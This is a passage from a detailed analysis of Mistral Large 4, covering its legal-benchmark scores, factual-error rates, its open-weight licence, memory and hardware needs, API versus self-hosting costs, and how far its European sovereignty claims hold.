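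The preview reportedly beat GPT-6 Astra on this test too. This would be less surprising given that GPT-6 Astra does poorly on some professional work. In Vals AI's legal test, it passed fewer than half as many tasks as either version of Large 4. A finance result from an outside evaluator would be better evidence than Mistral's comparison, particularly for the released version, since Mistral's claim was about the preview.

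### Harvey's legal agent test

The evidence on law is better because Vals AI tested both versions. It used the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce a finished piece of work, much as a junior lawyer would for a partner. The full set has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law and over 75,000 marking criteria, or about 62 per task.

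For Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the company used 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, and switched off internet access. Two other AI models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the work. A task passes only if it meets every criterion, and the final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. These are some of the results from 19 November:

| Model | Tasks passed | Minutes per task |
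|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 27.1% | 29 |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.0% | 239 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 21.7% | 22 |
| Large 4 (preview version) | 17.5% | 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | 16.3% | 50 |
| Large 4 (released version) | 15.8% | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.6% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.2% | 22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.7% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 9.2% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 7.1% | 33 |

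The released version scored lower than the preview, but only by two tasks out of 120. At these pass rates, a convincing lead would be about nine points, so the test doesn't show that the extra training made Large 4 worse at legal work. The released version was much faster than the preview and used 42% fewer tokens.

Mistral's claim that the preview led open models in law was reasonable at the time. The preview scored higher than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in this test, though chance could explain the margins. Muse Spark Open came out nine days later and scored 7.5 points higher than the preview. Muse Spark Open leads the released version of Mistral Large 4 by about nine points, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce, and it took almost four hours per task.

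This ranking looks very different from the general index, where Claude Opus 5.5 is 32 points ahead of Large 4. Here, Opus 5.5 is about seven points behind the released version. The strict marking may be part of the reason, because a single missed criterion fails the whole document. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria but passed only 16% of the tasks. With 62 criteria per task, a model that meets 95% of them misses about three on average. A failed document may therefore still be a useful draft, and a small change in thoroughness can move a model a long way up or down the table. The judges don't seem to have been biased towards their own makers' models, since most of those did badly.

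Artificial Analysis introduced a separate version of the test, also with 120 private tasks, in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Vals AI warns against comparing its own results with those from that version, because the two companies run the test differently.

### European languages and factual errors

No results in European languages appear to be public for either version of Large 4. According to KIberblick, the model card lists all 24 official EU languages as supported, but neither the list nor the multilingual training data shows how well the model works in them. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index is a language test.

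Large 4's refusals to answer questions about Tiananmen in Chinese show that good results in English don't guarantee good results in other languages. Mistral could test the model on the same questions in all 24 official EU languages and publish the scores. This would cost little compared with training the model, and would help the public bodies that Mistral hopes to win as customers.

Mistral also does not appear to have published a rate of factual errors. Artificial Analysis tests for these with AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline to answer. It reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

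Accuracy and hallucination rate can change independently. Inkling 2 Small answers 34% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 27%, so it gives about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions (0.27 × 66). The previous Inkling Small was nearly as accurate, at 32%, but its hallucination rate of 61% meant about 41 wrong answers, so a user would find the newer model much more trustworthy.

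Large 4's 26 points include its result on this test, but the combined score doesn't show whether the model tends to guess or to decline. Two models with the same index score could differ in this as much as the two Inklings do. A bank or law firm considering Large 4 would need the separate figures, or it could ask the model a few hundred questions from its own work and count the confident wrong answers.

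## The licence and the cost of running the model

A bank or law firm can pay Mistral per token to use Large 4 through the API, or download the weights and run the model on its own or rented servers. The licence lets most companies run the model themselves without paying Mistral, but the hardware costs so much that the API is usually cheaper.

### What the licence allows

Mistral calls its terms the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a short text based on the MIT licence. According to KIberblick, Mistral's licence lets people use, change, further train and pass on the model, commercially or non-commercially. Anyone who passes on the weights has to include the licence notice. Unsloth, for example, distributes its converted version under the same licence.

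Under the exception in paragraph 2, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of the model. The term covers services in which third parties reach the model through an API or other hosted endpoint and have "meaningful control over the inputs", the parameters or the training data. It excludes products that build the model into particular functions and services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs.

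The exception applies to the company, not only to the service. Read literally, it means a cloud company that sells access to Large 4 also needs Mistral's permission to use the model as a coding assistant for its own staff. A university that offers the model to outside researchers for free seems not to need permission, because the separate licence is only for commercial use.

### A bank, a software company and a cloud provider

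A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers for its employees needs no agreement with Mistral. The deciding term is "Model as a Service", which requires access by third parties, and the bank's staff are not third parties. If the bank pays a cloud company to run the model for it, the cloud company probably needs the licence, because the bank is then the third party. The bank should be able to avoid this by renting servers and installing the model itself.

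Whether the software company needs a separate licence depends on how much freedom its customers have. If its accounting software has a button that reads an invoice and fills in a form, the model performs one fixed function and the company doesn't need a separate licence. If the same software has a chat window in which customers can ask for anything, they may have "meaningful control over the inputs". KIberblick points out that the licence doesn't define where such control begins, and recommends asking Mistral first. Many ordinary products are therefore in doubt, since a chat window is now one of the most common ways to add a language model to software. A company that sends its customers' requests to Mistral's API avoids the question, because Mistral then runs the model.

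A cloud company that sells access to Large 4 through an API is the clearest example of "Model as a Service", and it needs a separate licence whatever its size. Microsoft and NVIDIA both offer the model, presumably under agreements with Mistral. OpenRouter also offers it but may not need an agreement, because it mostly forwards requests to other companies' servers.

### How other licences compare

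Large 3's Apache 2.0 licence and GLM-5.2's plain MIT licence would both allow all three companies to go ahead without asking permission. Mistral could therefore host GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, but Z.ai would need Mistral's permission to host Large 4. DeepSeek also used the MIT licence in 2025 for its R1 model and the later versions of V3.

Moonshot's terms are closer to Mistral's. According to KIberblick, Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement only from companies with group revenue of at least $20 million, but very large products have to display the model's name. Mistral's licence has no revenue threshold and doesn't require ordinary products to display the model's name.

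Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, which are "not authorized to exercise any rights under this license". A large bank could not use a model under those terms, even internally. The Large 4 licence is more generous to big customers but stricter towards small hosting companies.

| Licence | Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
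|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Large 3 | nobody |
| MIT | GLM-5.2 | nobody |
| Moonshot's licence | Kimi K3 | companies with group revenue of $20 million or more |
| Mistral's modified MIT of 2025 | earlier Mistral models | companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight | Large 4 | companies that sell the model as a service |

The restriction protects the money Mistral earns by serving its models, since a host that hasn't paid for the training can charge less. It also lets Mistral decide who may compete with its API, so customers can't count on competition to bring the price down.

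### Why "open weight" is the accurate term

The release announcement was correctly titled "Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight". Deutscher had called the model "open-source" in a headline three weeks earlier, and many others do the same.

There are two objections to calling Large 4 open source. The first is that Mistral's rule on model services restricts what kind of business people may use the model for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, doesn't accept licences with such restrictions.

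The second objection is that Mistral withholds the training code and detailed information about the training data, which the initiative's separate definition for AI, published in 2024, also requires. The European Open Source AI Index accused Mistral of "open-washing" for this when the company released Large 3, even though that model had a true open-source licence. The index argued that without documented data nobody can properly evaluate a model's performance. That goes too far, because outsiders can test a model on private tasks. They can't, however, check whether its training data contained the answers to public ones.

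People who use the looser term mean that anyone can download, change and share the model. That describes Large 3 reasonably well, since its licence permits any use, but it is harder to defend for Large 4.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into less memory

A computer stores each parameter as a fixed number of bits, and the memory for the weights is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

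The model's 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits. Storing them with fewer bits, which is called quantisation, saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is too few to cover both large and small parameters accurately. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore divides the parameters into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scaling factor. It stores each parameter as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.012, the factor is 0.002, because 6 × 0.002 = 0.012. A parameter of 0.0047 in the same block is divided by the factor to give 2.35, rounded to 2, and later read back as 0.004. A block of smaller parameters would have a smaller factor and finer steps.

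The scaling factor takes up 8 bits. Shared between 16 parameters, it adds half a bit to each, so NVFP4 really uses 4.5 bits per parameter. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that Mistral applied NVFP4 only to the experts and kept the other layers at 8 bits. With about 1,030 billion parameters in the experts and 20 billion elsewhere, the total is:

(1,030 × 4.5 / 8) + (20 × 8 / 8) ≈ 599 gigabytes

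These estimates are close to the file sizes that Digital Matters found on Hugging Face:

| Format | Estimate | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.1 TB | 2.1 TB |
| 8-bit (Mistral's main release) | 1.05 TB | 1.06 TB |
| NVFP4 | 0.60 TB | 0.61 TB |

The 16-bit file is no more accurate than Mistral's 8-bit release. Other developers made it by converting that release, so it takes twice the space and contains no extra information.

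Mistral reports that the NVFP4 version lost no accuracy on the tests it lists. Customers with long documents still have reason to check, because Mistral found that the same format made Large 3 worse beyond 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images.

Unsloth has gone further and published versions that average less than two bits per parameter. It measured how often each version's most likely next token was the same as the full model's:

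| Unsloth version | Size | Same top choice as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 97.8% |
| 3-bit | 493 GB | 96.6% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 90.6% |

The differences add up because a model makes this choice for every token. The smallest version, at 90.6% agreement, prefers a different token from the full model about once in every eleven. Many of those tokens will be harmless synonyms, but a single wrong one can break a long program. Unsloth's figures measure agreement with the full model, not success at tasks, so they don't show how many more programs would fail.

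### The servers it needs

A server has to keep all the weights in memory, since the model may use any expert for the next token. It also needs room for the key-value cache, which grows with the length and number of conversations. The next table shows how much memory common eight-GPU servers have left after loading the 8-bit version. The last column gives the set-ups listed by vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, as Digital Matters reports them.

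| Server | GPU memory | Left after 8-bit weights | Set-up listed by vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × NVIDIA H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | 8-bit on two servers |
| 8 × NVIDIA B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | NVFP4 on one server |
| 8 × NVIDIA B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | 8-bit on one server |
| 8 × AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | 1,240 GB | 8-bit on one server |

Buyers are most likely to misjudge the H200 server. The weights technically fit in its memory but leave almost no room for the cache. vLLM puts the load at 128 gibibytes (about 137 gigabytes) per GPU, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes. Large 3 ran on a single server of this type, according to vLLM, so a company that bought one for Large 3 needs a second to run Large 4 at 8 bits. The NVFP4 version would fit on one. H200s can't calculate in that format directly, but vLLM has a workaround for older GPUs, which Mistral recommended for Large 3 and which may also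 work for Large 4.

The memory needed for the context depends on the attention design. If Large 4 uses latent attention with Large 3's dimensions and stores each number in two bytes, the cache takes about 70 gigabytes per million tokens. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) describes an example from Hugging Face's guide that runs the NVFP4 version on eight GPUs, with up to 16 requests at once and at most 131,072 tokens in each. If every request is full, that is 2.1 million tokens, or about 147 gigabytes of cache. The program can use 85% of the GPU memory in this example. On eight B200s, that leaves roughly 570 gigabytes after the weights, which is plenty if the program splits the cache between the GPUs. The example does this with decode-context parallelism. Without it, each GPU may have to keep its own copy of the cache.

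The smallest practical server has four GPUs. Stanciuc reported that the NVFP4 version runs on four B200s or B300s. Four B200s have 720 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves at most 110 gigabytes after the model's weights are loaded. That is enough for about 1.5 million tokens of context in total, though less in practice because the software running the model also needs some memory. Four B300s leave much more memory free.

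An office with no data centre has fewer options. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) describes running GLM-5.3 on two DGX Stations, workstations that stand beside a desk. Each has less than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the NVFP4 version of Large 4 would need three of them. Unsloth's 1-bit version fits on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. That version may be good enough for one person to experiment with, but a company shouldn't judge the full model by it.

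### API prices

Mistral now charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. In October its documentation listed two prices for each kind of token, one twice the other. The lower prices were probably an introductory discount, since Mistral repeated only those in a second list on the same page. When it released the weights, it kept its prices close to the lower ones, and Digital Matters still quoted $2.10 for output on 24 November.

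| Model on Mistral's API | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4, preview version (full price) | $1.36 | $0.14 | $4.18 |
| Large 4, preview version (lower price) | $0.68 | $0.07 | $2.09 |
| Large 4, released version | $0.70 | $0.07 | $2.10 |
| Large 3 | $0.50 | – | $1.50 |
| GLM-5.4 (added on 2 December) | $1.40 | – | $4.40 |

The platform already offered GLM-5.3 and added GLM-5.4 in December. GLM-5.4 costs about twice as much per token as Large 4, which costs 40% more than Mistral charged for Large 3.

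The price per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. KIberblick cites Artificial Analysis' average cost for one task in its general index: $2.06 for Large 4, $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Large 4 costs less than half as much as GLM-5.3, which scores six points higher. DeepSeek's model scores higher than Large 4 and costs less than a third as much.

### When a rented server costs less

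Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-GPU server would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens per second, day and night, to cost less than the API. At $2.10 per million tokens, this implies a rent of about $128 an hour:

17,000 × 3,600 × $2.10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $128

The calculation makes renting look worse than it is, because the API also charges for input. Most business requests contain far more input than output. A fairer example uses these assumptions:

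- Each request has 3,000 input tokens, none of them cached, and 500 output tokens.
- The server costs $128 an hour, or $3,072 a day, and runs all the time.
- The company's staff cost the same either way.

The API then costs $0.0021 for the input and $0.00105 for the output, or $0.00315 per request. The server breaks even at:

$3,072 / $0.00315 ≈ 975,000 requests a day

That is about 11 requests per second, producing 5,600 output tokens per second, a third of Digital Matters' figure. The server could probably handle the load. It would process about 40,000 tokens of input and output per second, which needs roughly a fifth of the peak speed of eight Blackwell GPUs. But few companies have that many requests to send. A bank with 10,000 employees who each send 20 requests a day would send 200,000 in total and pay Mistral $630 a day, about a fifth of the server's rent.

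Coding agents use far more tokens. The 50-step session in the earlier example costs $0.59 through the API, so the server breaks even at about 5,200 sessions a day. A company with 500 developers could realistically reach about that number if each started ten sessions a day. But each token takes more compute to process when contexts are long, and that many sessions would keep the server close to its limit around the clock. Developers mostly work at the same hours, so the company would need several servers during the day and would still pay for them at night, when they would be idle.

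Cheaper hardware changes the result more than a different workload does. The next table adds a server with four rented GPUs, at the same price per GPU, and a company-owned server with eight. The owned server costs about $16 an hour, assuming Mistral's price of roughly $60,000 per GPU, a four-year life, and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

| Server | Cost per hour | Requests per day to break even | Coding sessions per day to break even |
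|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rented GPUs | $128 | 975,000 | 5,200 |
| Four rented GPUs | $64 | 488,000 | 2,600 |
| Eight owned GPUs | $16 | 122,000 | 650 |

On these figures the bank would save money by buying a server, but only if it already had the people to run it. Two more engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost about $1,100 a day, more than the bank's API bill. The bank would also pay more per GPU than Mistral, which buys thousands at a time, and would need a second server in case the first one failed. Digital Matters concludes that companies should host Large 4 themselves when their data can't leave their systems, not to save money. That is right for nearly everyone who rents, but a company that already runs its own GPUs and uses coding agents heavily could save money.

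## How far the claim of sovereignty holds

A company that spends more to run Large 4 on its own servers is mostly paying for control. In August Mistral said that every company and country should control the models it uses, choose where they run, control the computing capacity it needs to run more of them, and keep the value it builds by adapting them.

That definition is about the customer, whereas Bitkom, the German digital industry association, defines sovereignty for a country. Its head, Bernhard Rohleder, told DW that a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial abilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to buy the ones it doesn't develop. Neither definition requires a country to make everything itself, so an American chip in a French data centre doesn't refute Mistral's claim. The claim depends more on whether somebody outside Europe could stop a customer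 from using the model or force a supplier to hand over the customer's data.

### Chips

The United States could cut off Mistral's supply of chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on NVIDIA GPUs and served the preview from the same machines. AMD, the main alternative, is American too. US export rules cover both companies' advanced chips, even though factories in Taiwan make most of them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of these chips to most of the world, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. France was among 18 exempt allies, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The episode makes a US limit on sales to France conceivable, but not likely.

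An export ban would not switch off the chips Mistral already has. NVIDIA said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch. Mistral could lose spare parts, repairs and software updates, so its capacity would probably shrink over several years. The ban would do more damage to later models, which need more and newer chips.

Europe has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Mistral can't use that leverage by itself, because the Dutch government decides on export licences for the machines. That government has tended to tighten its rules under American pressure.

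### Data centres, training and weights

The claim of sovereignty is stronger for the data centres than for the chips inside them, since the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel is under French jurisdiction and most of the lenders are French. The lenders may be able to take the hardware if Mistral stops paying, as is common with such loans, but that is an ordinary business risk.

Nobody can undo the training or withdraw the DeepSeek research that Mistral drew on. But the claim of sovereignty is weak on training data, which is undisclosed. Customers can't look up which texts the model was trained on, although Mistral writes that open weights let them "see" inside a model.

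The weights are the strongest support for Mistral's claim of sovereignty. Neither Mistral nor any government can remotely disable a copy on a customer's server. Even the American rule of January 2025, which would have restricted exports of some models' weights, did not cover published weights. A customer with a copy can keep using it if Mistral goes bankrupt, changes owners or comes under sanctions. The licence doesn't prevent this for most companies that don't sell the model as a service.

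A copy loses value quickly, though. Medium 3.5 is six months older than Large 4 and scores far below it on the Artificial Analysis general index. A customer who kept the older model would still control it completely, but would probably not want to use it for much. Keeping control of a useful model therefore also depends on somebody continuing to publish better weights.

### Hosting and the law that applies

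When it launched the preview, Mistral promised to operate a European deployment "end-to-end, independently of other digital service providers and under European law". If the service works as described, no American company handles the requests, so an American order to such a company would not affect them.

The evidence for the claim of sovereignty is Mistral's own statement. It is unclear whether the end-to-end deployment is the same service as the EU address. If it is, the exception for transfers to sub-processors fits badly with the word "independently". A customer who cares about this should ask Mistral for a list of every company that may handle its requests.

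The sub-processors matter because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. The law plainly covers Google Cloud, one of Mistral's sub-processors. US authorities might also try to use the law against Mistral itself, which does business in the United States and offers a US address. Mistral would have better grounds to resist than an American company, and no such order against it appears to be public.

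Outside certification would be stronger evidence than a promise. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI awards its SecNumCloud certificate to cloud services that meet its security rules and are protected from non-European law. The requirements include limits on non-EU ownership of the provider, set at 24% for any single shareholder and 39% for all such shareholders together. Mistral cited no such certificate when it announced the European deployment.

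European authorities also have legal power over Mistral. French courts can order the company to hand over data it holds, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model. A German ministry that replaces an American model with Mistral's would still depend on a foreign company, but one subject to EU law, which Germany helps to write.

### Who owns Mistral

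Mistral's shareholders are more international than its image suggests. ASML holds about 11%, according to reports cited by DW, and NVIDIA and the firm of American investor Marc Andreessen also have stakes. In September, the South Korean chipmaker Samsung led the €3 billion funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to an AFP report in Euractiv, *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*.

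The size of the round limits how much Samsung can have bought. Together, the investors in the round received about 14% of the company if the €21 billion valuation includes the new money (3 / 21), or 12.5% if it doesn't (3 / 24). Samsung's stake must be smaller than that, unless it already owned shares. ASML's 11% would have shrunk to about 9.5% unless it bought more in this round.

Holdings of that size don't let anyone order Mistral to cut off a customer, and having an American shareholder doesn't by itself bring a French company under American law. Investors can still influence strategy through the board. It is unclear how the votes are divided or whether non-European investors together exceed SecNumCloud's 39% limit.

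A sale of the whole company would be a more serious threat. France could prevent one, because foreign buyers need government approval to take control of French companies in sensitive technologies, including AI. That protection depends on the government of the day wanting to use it.

### Own servers or Mistral's API

The same event can affect two customers very differently, depending on who runs the model.

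| Event | Customer runs the weights on its own servers | Customer uses Mistral's API |
|---|---|---|
| Washington stops chip sales to France | The model keeps running, but adding servers gets harder | The service keeps running, but may run short of capacity |
| American authorities want the customer's data | They have to go to the customer | They could approach Mistral or an American sub-processor |
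| A French court wants the data | It has to order the customer to produce it | It can order Mistral to produce what it has stored |
| Mistral fails or is sold | The customer keeps the model but may get no new versions | The service may change or end |
| Mistral's servers are overloaded | No effect | Requests are slow or fail |

Unlike users of a closed model, API customers can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Finding the servers and staff could take weeks or months, so a company that wants this protection should prepare before it needs to move.

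Mistral writes that most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Customers in the cloud are easier to cut off. A bank that installs Large 4 on rented Microsoft servers controls its copy of the weights, but Microsoft could still be ordered to close the bank's account. Microsoft plans to let customers run Mistral's models in fully disconnected environments, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. That would remove the risk of a remote shut-off, though the customer would presumably still need Microsoft for software updates.

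### European Compute Units and the gigawatt

To serve more customers on its own machines, Mistral needs far more capacity than it has, and it wants large companies to commit to paying for it in advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, describes the arrangement as a forward sale:

1. A company commits money to Mistral for about five years, with no early exit.
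2. Mistral uses these commitments as proof of demand when it raises money for data centres.
3. The commitments become European Compute Units, which the company can spend on any of Mistral's computing products once the capacity exists.

The buyer therefore takes on some of the risk that Mistral builds late or not at all. It also gives up some freedom in the name of sovereignty, because it can't leave for five years even if a competitor becomes cheaper. Mistral softens this commitment by letting customers change how they use the capacity and by hosting other developers' open models.

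Mistral calls five companies its anchor group: ASML, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc points out that two of them are weak evidence of demand in the open market. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in 2025, and an order from Caisse des Dépôts is in effect an order from the French state.

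Mistral is aiming for up to one gigawatt by 2030. In August, Stanciuc wrote that almost none of it existed. What Mistral has and what it plans are very different in size:

- **In use:** the 3,800 GPUs that trained Large 4 and served the preview.
- **Paid for:** the 13,800 GPUs financed in March, which may include those 3,800. It is unclear how many are running.
- **Planned:** the rest of the gigawatt.

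The GPUs for a gigawatt would cost roughly $19 billion to $33 billion, not counting buildings and power lines. September's entire funding round, about $3.5 billion, would cover between a tenth and a fifth of that. The estimate uses the March price of roughly $60,000 per GPU. At the ratio planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel (13,800 GPUs to 44 megawatts), a gigawatt would power about 314,000 GPUs. If Mistral counts only the 1.8 kilowatts or so that each GPU draws in its rack, the number rises to about 554,000.

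One of the biggest customers for this capacity will be Microsoft, an American company. In July it signed a "multibillion dollar" deal to use Mistral's GPUs in Europe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026). Neither company disclosed the exact value or the amount of computing power. Microsoft's money helps Mistral build capacity, but European customers can't use the GPUs that Microsoft has reserved.

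### Adoption since October

Few organisations have publicly committed to Large 4 since its release. Orange Cyberdefense has announced plans, Booz Allen has endorsed the model, and Microsoft and NVIDIA offer it to their customers. Other large agreements came before the preview: the anchor group signed up in August, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a partnership with Mistral on 16 September, three weeks before the preview. Private companies often don't announce which models they use, so adoption may be wider.

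No government appears to have announced that it uses Large 4, and the most ambitious public project has stalled. In November 2025, the French and German governments announced plans for a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP. 凤凰网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese Global Times article based largely on German reports, lists the partnership's four aims: AI software for public administration, agents for public bodies, joint innovation labs, and AI for managing public finances. The four parties intended to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026.

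They did not sign it. On 9 October the newspaper *Die Welt* reported that Germany had left the project, and a government spokesperson said Berlin currently had no plans to buy from Mistral. The German technology site Hardwareluxx also reported a withdrawal (Gerke, in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*). Five days later the digital ministry denied the withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online (2026).

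The government's answer to a parliamentary question helps to reconcile these accounts. The Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) reported on 3 December that Germany had never made a binding agreement, only signed a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation. The ministry could therefore deny withdrawing, because it had no contract to withdraw from, even though Mistral still had no order.

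*Der Spiegel* had already reported in September that the agreement was stuck, so Germany's hesitation is not a judgment on Large 4. German media suggested that competition might be one reason. Germany's Aleph Alpha has merged with Canada's Cohere, and the combined company also sells sovereign AI to the public sector. Neither the German government nor Mistral has given a reason.

### Ecosia's switch

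The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI with Mistral in May, partly for Mistral's independence, but left after five months. In *Our AI just got even better*, Ecosia wrote that a European provider would support independent technology "not subject to political whims", might let it host its own AI one day, and used a more energy-efficient model.

In October it moved to open-weight models, including the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, through the German platform Melious. Christian Kroll, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, explained the decision in an interview with Politico, which several outlets reported. His reasons were:

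- **Quality.** He was disappointed with Mistral's models and thought they were a year behind the competition, as Onizuka (2026), in *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises*, reports.
- **Reliability.** Ecosia had repeated technical problems, including overloaded servers.
- **Cost.** TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the switch roughly halved Ecosia's costs while improving quality and performance.
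- **Sovereignty and energy.** Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, lists doubts about sovereignty and an objection to nuclear power among Kroll's complaints.

The interview appeared two days after the preview of Large 4 opened, so Kroll was almost certainly criticizing the quality of earlier models, and that criticism was fair. Medium 3.5 scores far below GLM-5.3 on the general index, though Large 4 has closed most of the gap. Using GLM can't alone explain the lower cost, because GLM costs more per token than Large 4 on Mistral's platform. Ecosia may be sending easy requests to smaller models, or Melious may charge less.

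Overloaded servers are a problem with Mistral's hosting, so Ecosia could have asked another European company to run one of Mistral's open models. It chose Chinese models instead, which suggests that quality and price mattered more to it than where a model came from. The nuclear objection is the least convincing as an environmental argument, because nuclear power makes France's electricity much lower in carbon than Germany's.

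Ecosia arguably gained control by Mistral's own definition, because it can now choose among several models instead of relying on one developer, and it still buys from a European company. But Ecosia is one customer, and it has an unusual need to answer a high volume of mostly ordinary questions at a low price. A defence ministry might accept a weaker or more expensive model to get a supplier under European law.

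### Whether a European origin matters

If GLM and Large 4 run in the same data centre, on the same chips and under the same contract, a foreign government has about the same power to interrupt either one. Critics of the sovereignty case can therefore make a strong argument that Europe could spend its money on data centres, download the best open weights from anywhere, and replace them whenever a better model appears. Training a competitor is expensive and has so far produced a model that trails the Chinese ones. It also leaves Europe dependent on American hardware, which WorldPing's *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, a summary of a Fortune article, identifies as the weakness.

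Supporters can reply that a model's origin affects its answers. *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, by the think tank cep, says that DeepSeek censors politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases and that its R1 model adds Chinese propaganda even to answers about lifestyle and culture. It also considers European open models good enough for most industrial uses. This objection is strong for schools, media and public services, but weaker for a company that wants to fix a program. Mendès France also found Chinese-language refusals in Large 4, so customers should test a model rather than rely on its nationality.

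Supporters have a better argument about the future. Downloaded weights protect a customer against losing today's model, but only a working laboratory with trained researchers and enough chips can make the next one. The June suspension of two Anthropic models showed how quickly access can disappear, and *KI-Abschaltung entlarvt Europas digitale Verwundbarkeit* (manage it) presents it as a warning to European companies. In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Arthur Mensch warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it stops building frontier models, and the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL agrees that Europe needs its own.

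The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether foreign developers keep publishing their best weights. While they do, Ecosia's approach is cheaper and gives customers better models. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access, and American developers could also stop publishing. Europe would still have GLM-5.4 in either case, but if progress continues at the recent pace, that model could look as dated within a year as Medium 3.5 does now. Mistral would then be one of the few companies able to offer European customers a newer model to run themselves, if it could still buy the chips to train it.
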